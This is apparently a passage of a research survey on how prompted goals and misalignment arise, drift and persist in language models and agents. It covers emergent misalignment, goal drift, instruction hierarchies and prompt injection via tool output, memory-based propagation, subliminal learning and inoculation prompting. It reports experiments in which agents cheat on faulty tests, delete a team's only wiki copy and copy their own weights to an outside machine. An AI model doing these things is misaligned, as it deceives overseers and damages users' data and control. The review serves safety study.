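Fine-tuning seems to spread misalignment less evenly than prompting does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful on more distant questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar pattern after training on wrong career advice. Misaligned answers were most common on questions about safety and harm, which are closer to the training data, but also appeared, less often, on questions about everyday relationships.

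According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model can appear safe on ordinary tests after developers try to correct it, but still give misaligned answers when a question includes cues from the original training data. Similarity to that data therefore affects which answers change, even in the case that first suggested a general change of character.

Li, Dai and colleagues found no such pattern when they put eight harmful answers in the prompt instead. The correlation averaged +0.43 and varied widely between models. They conclude that a persona from a prompt differs from emergent misalignment after fine-tuning. But their eight examples answered varied questions rather than narrow ones, and the distances were apparently still those from the fine-tuning data, so we can't tell from this test whether the effect of narrow examples in a prompt weakens with distance from those examples. Liu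 and colleagues' comparison of related and unrelated questions is better evidence, and it suggests that the effect weakens only slightly, though it covers one model and sorts questions by topic instead of measuring activations.

### Differences between models

Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested showed no gap between demonstrations and documents. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs, a third kind of example. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of about 6 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance. In a screening test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either form. The test had only 32 answers per condition, so it could have missed a weak effect. A model with a true rate of 5% would give no misaligned answers in 32 about one time in five. Open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion weights showed no consistent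 gap even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

The source of a text also affected some models more than others. When asked to continue, Gemini gave misaligned answers 52.4% of the time if the harmful financial advice was in its own earlier turns and 44.8% if it came from a software tool. Grok's rates were 35.2% and 1.0%. One possible reason is that some models better distinguish their own messages from other text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 25 open models represent their own messages differently from the same text in a user's or operator's message. Nobody has tested whether this predicts emergent misalignment.

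Neither account explains these differences without further assumptions. Under task inference, a resistant model might have a very low prior for a reckless assistant, or it might infer that character but not adopt it. Under retrieval, the model's safety training might suppress what it retrieves. Testing either explanation would require measuring the prior or the suppression separately. Liu and colleagues looked for a mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B and found a direction in its activations that tracked the combination of harmful content and a request to continue. Steering along this direction had no clear effect beyond that of control directions, so they make no claim about the cause.

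Misaligned answers can also become less common as examples are added. In one set of tests on Gemini, financial demonstrations produced about 40% misaligned answers with two to eight examples but only 7.8% with 64, as refusals increased. The rate should have risen if each example simply added evidence for a reckless character. A long run of bad advice may make the prompt easier for the model to classify as harmful. But this test used a single series of examples, so the later ones may just have been less effective.

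### Presentation as a means of steering

How an operator presents a text to a model can matter as much as the text's content. Systems that search documents, call tools and replay old conversations put all this material into one prompt. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the same search results, a mixture of safe and harmful advice, either as evidence or as behaviour to follow. When the results were presented as behaviour to follow, the share of unsafe answers to questions on the same subjects rose from 1.0% to 18.8% for finance and from 2.6% to 54.5% for sports.

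The way examples are presented can also protect a model. When a user's message contained harmful answers and told Gemini to continue them, between 40% and 56% of its answers were misaligned. When a system message described the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in any of the four conditions was misaligned. The system message also had higher priority than the user's message, which may account for part of the effect. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to get around the system message.

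Marks and colleagues describe a parallel in training, where fine-tuning on insecure code does not cause broad misalignment if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. They explain that the request makes the bad code evidence of obedience rather than malice.

Labels protect less when the example is also a solution to the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents could see a teammate's earlier work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents cheated too, and 68% still did when it came with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat then cheated themselves.

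Retrieval explains this result better than it explains the answers to unrelated questions, because the teammate's code was a close match that showed how to pass the test. Telling GPT-4.1 that the record only described what teammates had done reduced cheating only from 86% to 80%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. For the more susceptible models, removing a bad solution from the shared record would probably work better than labeling it as rejected.

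## How well a prompted goal holds while the prompt is in context

Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, even though their prompt still contained a written rule against cheating.

### Goals and repeated patterns

A model has a prompted goal if it keeps choosing actions that promote the outcome given in the prompt, even when the task changes, when other instructions conflict with it, and when the words that set the goal are far back in the context. This definition is based on observable behavior, without assuming anything about what the model wants.

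An agent that is repeating a pattern can look for a long time like one that is pursuing its goal. Suppose an agent has to keep a fund's carbon emissions low and buys shares in the same solar company every quarter. It may be pursuing low emissions, or it may be copying its first purchase. An observer can tell which only when the goal and the pattern call for different actions, for example if the solar company buys a coal mine.

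Under similarity retrieval, a goal should weaken as nearer and more similar material accumulates, including the model's own past actions. Under task inference, it should hold while later text is consistent with it and give way once enough contrary evidence builds up. For example, let the instruction have a weight of 10 in a kernel average and each contrary action a weight of 1. For task inference, let the odds in favour of the goal start at 99 to 1 and halve with each contrary action:

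| Contrary actions | Goal's share under retrieval | Goal's probability under inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 71% | 86% |
| 7 | 59% | 44% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | under 0.1% |

The inferred goal holds better at first and then collapses, the same kind of tipping point that Bigelow and colleagues found for personas. Actions that fit the goal strengthen it on both accounts, so a long run without distractions can't distinguish the two accounts. A temporary goal is a better test. If an agent is prompted to pursue profit first and low emissions later, its early purchases follow the prompt and aren't evidence against the later goal. Retrieval predicts that those purchases will still pull the agent towards profit.

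### Instructions in long conversations

In an early experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. One copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to answer joyfully. At each round, the researchers replaced the last message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own system prompt less and less and gradually adopted its partner's.

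The second result is hard to explain by task inference, since a partner's cheerfulness is poor evidence about the model's own instructions. It fits with the model copying nearby text. In a smaller Llama model, the share of one head's attention on the system prompt also fell from turn to turn, while staying nearly level within each turn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only a correlation between the two declines.

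Newer models still become less reliable at following instructions as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% as conversations grew, and by over 40% when models had to follow several constraints at once. Length seems to be only part of the cause. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) compared two sets of conversations with the same number of turns, one in which users withdrew or replaced requests and one in which they didn't. Performance fell much less when requests stayed the same, so outdated instructions evidently do more harm than extra turns.

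### Agents under pressure to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either high profits or low emissions, while news articles and emails contained arguments for the other but no instructions to switch. The drift score compares an agent's investments under this pressure with those it made without it. For example, if an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

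When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, the four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal and ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift. But Arike and colleagues point out that an agent can score well by repeating its early purchases, so high scores aren't clear evidence of a goal in the stricter sense.

The goal-switching test addresses that objection. The system prompt set low emissions as the main goal but told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain value. All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, as the retrieval account predicts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it left a few old holdings unsold.

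To find the cause, they altered the profit phase in two ways. In one version, they replaced it with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the system prompt explains little of it. In the other, they kept the user's messages but replaced each of the agent's replies with the same line of gibberish. The more of these replies the context contained, the worse the models did afterwards.

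An agent that copies gibberish gets a high drift score mainly because it can't trade, which is different from adopting a rival goal. Still, the result shows that a model's apparent past behaviour can override an instruction. Most correlations between this test and the original weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence for pattern-matching only suggestive.

### Inherited drift

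Later models drift much less under the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over 30 steps in five newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal in the system prompt.

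Retrieval easily explains the takeover result because the transcript is full of similar decisions. Task inference can also explain it, if a model infers from 30 steps of ignored instructions that it is playing an agent that ignores them.

In another test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. Reasoning may help because the model restates the goal in writing just before it acts. That would help under retrieval by placing the goal nearby, and under inference by making the model weigh the prompt against its past behaviour.

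Some models could also identify the right goal but not fully act on it. In the longest goal-switching runs after a takeover, they put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental stocks they already held, although the prompt required them to use the whole budget. So a model's stated goal doesn't prove that the goal controls its actions. Most models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to rank patients, so these results depend a good deal on the environment.

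### When pressure agrees with trained values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in random order and a rule to follow throughout. Comments in the code argued against the rule. In one condition, the rule told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a repeated security check, and the comments argued for security. The model never broke the rule on the first task, but broke it in every run by the ninth. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted from the rule far less.

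This asymmetry fits task inference well. If training has given the model a strong prior for secure code, a rule against security starts with less support, so less contrary evidence should be enough to overturn it. Explaining the asymmetry by retrieval requires an extra assumption, such as attention heads that attend more to text about security. The rise to 100% is an average over ten runs, so the model could have abandoned the rule gradually in each run or suddenly at a different task each time.

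The drift in this case was towards safer code, but models can also drift the other way. Grok Code Fast 1 had a rule to anonymise user records, and comments about lost accuracy led it to break the rule. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the model may have had weaker safety training.

### Hours of ordinary work

Current agents hardly drift when they have no rival goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours, with around a thousand model calls per game and several compactions, in which a summary replaces the older part of the context. An AI reviewer sampled operations from each quarter of a run and judged that between 96% and 100% of them still served the task.

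On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan in 100% of sampled operations at first and 91.4% in the last quarter, but all of its sampled work still served the task. Most of the departures came from changes approved after it had written the plan. This is better evidence that the model had a goal than strict adherence to the plan would be, because its actions changed but still served the same outcome. However, a half-built game also keeps showing the model what to build, so both similarity retrieval and task inference predict that it will keep pursuing the goal.

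A model's manner is less stable than its task. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, copied the state of real coding sessions at various points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a new chat, many models say they have no preferences. After one long session, 17 of 23 models gave answers that were at least 0.3 points further from that assistant manner, on a scale from 0 to 3, than their answers after filler text of the same length.

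In the full set of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and didn't grow. Text from unrelated coding sessions caused a similar shift, and compaction didn't remove it. This fits neither prediction of gradual weakening. The shift could level off early because the model infers from the first few pages what kind of conversation it is in, or because attention stops rising as examples accumulate, as in the heads that Gao and Gao traced. The size of the shift is uncertain, since AI judges disagreed even about its average direction. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues found a large shift in Opus 5, almost none in GPT-6 and one in between in Fable 5.1.

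*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far three open models moved from their default assistant character during conversations, using a direction in their activations that separates that character from others. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In these conversations, then, the model's position depended more on the current message than on gradual drift.

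### Whether cheating agents copied an action or inferred a norm

When Vaid's agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared their work, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. They may have learned from the cheat how to pass the faulty test, or learned from its acceptance what the team allowed.

Copying can't explain some of the results. Among agents that saw no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that didn't read this. The effect of labels also suggests that agents weren't just copying. A chat warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20% when the cheat they saw had no label, but 82% still cheated after the same warning when the record marked it as accepted.

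Other results, such as the spread of rejected cheats, are better explained by copying, or at least by borrowing a method. Agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 versus 11 of 84), though both showed that cheating was acceptable. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so they weren't copying word for word.

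After seeing a record of an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The tendency therefore carried over to a new task, as a goal would, but the first problem was still in the context. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% if the first record had shown an accepted cheat and 32% if it had been empty.

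In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Most likely, the example showed agents how to cheat, the label indicated that cheating was allowed, and both effects depended on the record being in view.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to prevent such failures by training models to give some sources priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's order: system messages first, then the application developer, the user, and text returned by tools. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the answers that the higher-ranked sources allow and $C_i$ the answers that satisfy the next source. The rule is

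$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, a user can still ask for an answer in French, but a request for the PIN has no effect.

Ranking sources changes both predictions. Under retrieval, it adds weight to the system prompt. If the weight in the earlier example rises from 10 to 100, the goal's share falls to half after 100 contrary items instead of 10, so enough contrary items still outweigh the goal. Under inference, ranking makes text from a lower source weaker evidence about what to do. If each contrary item divides the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, the goal lasts until the 49th item instead of the seventh. If the model treats such text as no evidence, the goal holds however many contrary items follow.

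Guo and colleagues had a model write messages that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, and trained GPT-5-Mini by rewarding it for following the instruction anyway. Its average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human attackers who adapted to its answers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%.

Results still vary widely between models. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, and overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over instructions hidden in tool output only 69.6% of the time. Adding an order to ignore attempts to override the system's rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on comparable requests.

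These conflicts all involved a single user message. *IHDec* (2026) reports that even a model trained to distinguish text by its role did worst in longer conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt twice. The paper attributes this largely to the earlier exchanges, which reinforce the pattern the user asked for.

Another gap is the model's own past actions. Guo and colleagues' ranking omits them, while *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks conversation history below the user and above tools. Past actions also aren't instructions, so a model could learn to reject conflicting instructions and still imitate its own earlier actions.

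Menon and colleagues found that when the system prompt and a user message set opposite goals, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, but they reliably adopted the new goal when the researchers rewrote the system prompt.

The newest models may be better at keeping to their instructions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test doesn't cover what happens when an agent takes over a long transcript in which another agent has already abandoned the goal.

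## What remains after the prompt is removed

A prompt does not change a model's weights, so a new conversation starts from the same model as before. Without the demonstrations, the model has nothing to look up under similarity retrieval and no evidence about the task under task inference. A prompted goal can carry over to a new conversation only if the model rereads text that conveys it or training changes the weights to include it.

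### Text that comes back

An operator's system prompt appears at the start of every conversation. Agents also keep memory files, summaries of earlier work and messages to one another, which they load or come across in later sessions. The model gets the goal by rereading this text each time, so deleting the text ends its influence.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can pass on a goal through its memory. Each of its 20 scenarios has two sessions. In the first, a system prompt gives the agent a harmful or unwanted goal, but the agent lacks the means to act on it. In the second, a new agent has the means and inherits the first agent's notes, but its system prompt is neutral and its task is unrelated. In one scenario, the first agent treats a team's wiki folder as a security risk but can't delete files, so it leaves a note. The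 second agent, whose task is to commit some code, reads the note and deletes the folder, which was the team's only copy of the wiki.

Across ten models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's prompt stated it explicitly. When the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, the rate was 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both agents had neutral prompts, the second never pursued the goal. This behavior is therefore possible, but the rates don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues ran an automated search for an effective prompt for each model and scenario. Some of the explicit prompts also told the first agent to record the goal for later sessions.

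Das and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and scenario by inserting up to 100 unrelated sessions that added notes of their own. In five of the eight, the rate of the unwanted action stayed close to the highest the original note could produce. Simple retrieval predicts that unrelated notes would dilute the goal. That may have happened to GPT-5 Mini, whose rate fell as 59 kilobytes of other text accumulated. In the other two combinations where the rate fell, a later agent judged the note itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a warning that it was malicious, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked it against the environment and flagged it as inconsistent. Task inference predicts that contrary evidence will overturn the goal, as it did in these two cases.

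Notes don't pass on every behaviour so well. When fresh agents took over from Vaid's cheating agents with only written notes, an accepted cheat in the earlier session hardly raised their rate of cheating. Unlike the agents in Das and colleagues' scenarios, the agents they replaced had no unfinished goal to hand on.

A successor can also be a different model from the one that wrote the notes. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal of copying its own weights to an outside machine in 1 of 8 runs when it had to rely on notes from its own first session, and in 5 of 8 when the notes came from GPT-5 Mini. Screening the notes or removing the memory tool made inheritance rarer but did not stop it, partly because agents left notes in ordinary files instead.

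Something similar has happened outside a planned memory test. Das and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents running cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI left notes in an internal package registry, and agents in later runs built on them.

Memory can also distort behaviour when no agent has a bad goal, for example by turning a user's remark about one task into a standing instruction for all tasks. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,079 test cases of memory problems, including memories that are too general or attribute something to the wrong person. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) tests whether a stored preference changes the answer to a factual question or affects topics it was never meant for.

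### Context distillation

A developer can also train the effect of a prompt into the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, called context distillation, and applied it to a prompt of fourteen conversations that had turned a pretrained model into a basic assistant.

Fine-tuning on the prompt's own text would have a different effect. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list becomes more likely to produce such lists, but it doesn't expect 64 at the start of a new conversation. Context distillation instead trains the model to predict text as if the prompt were still there:

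$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text after it, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and it is zero only when they match. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the steps:

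1. Put the prompt in front of many passages, half of them from the pretraining data and half from the question site Stack Exchange.
2. Run the original model and store the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position after the prompt.
3. Remove the prompt and train a model on the same passages to match the stored probabilities.

Suppose the prompt asks for direct answers and a user asks whether Pluto is a planet. With the prompt, the model starts its answer with "No" with probability 0.8 and "Well" with probability 0.2. Without it, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. If training raises the probability of "No" without the prompt to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.09, and at 0.8 it reaches zero.

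Under task inference, perfect distillation would turn the prompted model's posterior into the distilled model's prior. In the earlier example with three labels, five demonstrations raised the probability of the task from 1% to 71%. A model distilled from that prompt would start at 71% with no demonstrations, and three more would raise the probability to 99%. Enough contrary evidence could still make another task more probable. Under retrieval, the distilled model has no demonstrations to search, so it has to reproduce the prompted model's behaviour through a different mechanism.

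The copy isn't perfect in practice. People who compared the two versions of the assistant preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. The result also depends on which passages the developer trains on, since the loss constrains the model only on those.

Later methods changed what the student learns from. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) gives the teacher and student different templates and adds a step that extracts part of the teacher's output. For example, the teacher can reason step by step while the student learns to give only the final answer.

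In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student answer without the prompt, then correct each token using the prompted teacher's probabilities, so the student is trained on its own mistakes. They also use the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student most for tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. On medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4% without a prompt, 72.2% with one and 76.7% without one after distillation.

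*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes the prompted model's performance as the upper limit for context distillation, but these students exceeded it. One possible reason is that they also practised on the task's own questions, so their gain over the prompted model isn't evidence that they absorbed the prompt's instructions more deeply.

Distillation can also make a memory permanent. Ye and colleagues had a small Qwen3 model write down lessons from its attempts at a grid game. It won 6.3% of games without these notes, 31.4% with them in the prompt, and 38.3% after distillation. Clearing the memory would no longer remove the lessons. The same step could in principle make an unwanted note permanent if a developer distilled an agent's memory without checking it.

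### Training on text that a prompted model wrote

A prompted trait can pass into another model's weights without anyone intending it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed their design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves some animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and ask the student for its favourite animal.

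In the wolf experiment, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The student reached the higher figure only with the system prompt used in training, Qwen's default, which mentions no animals. With no system prompt, the matching student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the trained changes only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. The preference in these students was therefore largely a response to a familiar context.

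Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer by the weights that teacher and student start from. A simplified version of the argument begins with shared weights $\theta_0$ and a teacher that fine-tuning has moved to $\theta_0+\delta$. If $J$ describes how the outputs on number lists change with the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and

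$$\delta\cdot(\eta J^\top J\delta)=\eta\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\geq 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even though the number lists have nothing to do with animals. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the guarantee fails. The argument applies most directly to a fine-tuned teacher, because a prompted teacher still has the weights $\theta_0$, so there is no single $\delta$ for the student to move along.

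Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, but later work did. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained students on number lists from fine-tuned teachers, using small Pythia models with 160 million weights. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did:

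| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer therefore occurs without shared starting weights, but it is far stronger with them. The last column leaves out students that didn't beat the controls, so it overstates the typical effect in the lower rows.

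Part of the signal was in the frequencies of individual numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then trained students on lists of numbers drawn at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. A filter for words about animals can't detect a preference carried by number frequencies.

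Tang and colleagues also disagree with Nief and colleagues about LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a Pythia model while training all the weights. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA in general, though LoRA may matter in the Qwen models.

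### Inoculation prompting

A prompt during training can also stop a trait from spreading. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted trait in every training example and then uses the model without that request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both. When each training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

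Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the training examples are. When a model gives the right next token probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and a training step raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the model begins an answer in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when the prompt asks for Spanish. Then $1-p$ is 0.99 without the prompt and 0.10 with it. Because the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training with it puts little pressure on the model to make Spanish the default.

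In a test of the explanation, a model was first taught that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect, so the explanation is incomplete.

Inoculation prompting also works against emergent misalignment, and task inference suggests a similar explanation. If the training prompt calls the assistant malicious, its harmful answers are weaker evidence of its character in other conversations. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models.

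Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to training data in which a model cheats on coding tests, flatters users or writes abusive replies. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave more protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. Telling the model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

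Some of the benefit might come from removing any prompt that was present throughout training, whatever it said. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones in the coding tests, so this can't be the whole explanation there. Suppressing a bad behaviour also doesn't teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim.

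Prompts can usually still elicit the trait. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of harmful advice under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

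Other prompts can bring the trait back, even prompts with the opposite instruction. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions with a particular format. Inoculation nearly eliminated this behavior when the model was tested without a system prompt, but the rate approached 100% with the training prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The model also identified itself as Hitler in a substantial share of answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

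Kwon and colleagues found that similarity of wording only partly predicts which prompts bring the trait back. They compared the model's activations just before its answer under each test prompt with the average during inoculated training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the similarity of these activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the prompts' text. For a model inoculated against capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. These correlations don't show that similar activations cause the trait to return. The result does resemble what Gao and Gao found in the retrieval circuits they traced, where the relevant similarity is also in the model's encoding of the text.

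Training a model on its own outputs can weaken the training prompt's later effect. When GPT-4.1 was trained on obvious lies it had written itself, the training prompt later led to 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the lies. Milder and opposite prompts had no measured effect on the version trained on its own lies. The same change didn't help Qwen3-32B, so it isn't reliable.

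### Weights that change during reading

Some experimental models blur the line between prompting and training by updating part of their weights as they read. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) gives the basic rule. After predicting each token, the model takes a gradient step on its error:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates one matrix in each feedforward block at test time, so that developers can add the method to existing language models. This trains the model on the prompt by changing its weights, which stay fixed in implicit gradient descent.

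In *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026), the model reads a context in chunks and updates its "fast weights" on each one. The operator can then delete the text, and its content still affects the answers. The operator can also restore the original model by resetting the fast weights when the conversation ends. A goal given in the conversation would remain after its text was deleted, until the reset. If the operator never reset the weights, one conversation could influence the next without leaving a note to inspect. These methods are still in research, and there is little evidence yet about how well they preserve a goal.

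### A goal or a habit

A prompt's effects may generalise differently once they are trained into the weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave pretrained models the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could generalise surprisingly narrowly, and the prompted models did better in some cases. Prompting had no such advantage on the artificial languages in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), where fine-tuning did better on strings like those in training and the two did equally well on other strings. In Chan and colleagues' small transformers, information in the weights, rather than in the prompt, led to rule-based answers.

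The 2025 study also found that adding a model's in-context inferences to the fine-tuning data narrowed the gap. A developer who wanted to instil low emissions as a goal could prompt a model to work out what the goal requires in many unfamiliar situations, then train on those conclusions as well as the original instruction. Training only on purchases of solar shares might teach the model to buy solar shares without teaching it the broader goal.

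By the definition used for prompted goals, a trained-in goal should lead to different actions when circumstances change. The wolf preference and the inoculated traits look more like habits, because an irrelevant change to the system prompt can switch them on or off. The distilled medical prompt improved answers to the same type of question, and either a goal or a habit could explain that improvement.

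The memory experiments come closest to showing that a goal remains, since the inherited note led to action in a new task. But Das and colleagues counted one particular tool call as success in each scenario, so an agent could succeed by following the note literally. In a further test, successors attempted the call in 72% of runs when the opportunity was present and in 32% when it was absent or unsuitable. In those latter cases, an agent pursuing the outcome should have waited or found another way. A better test would remove the expected method, leave a different one that serves the same goal, and check whether the model uses it once the prompt is gone.
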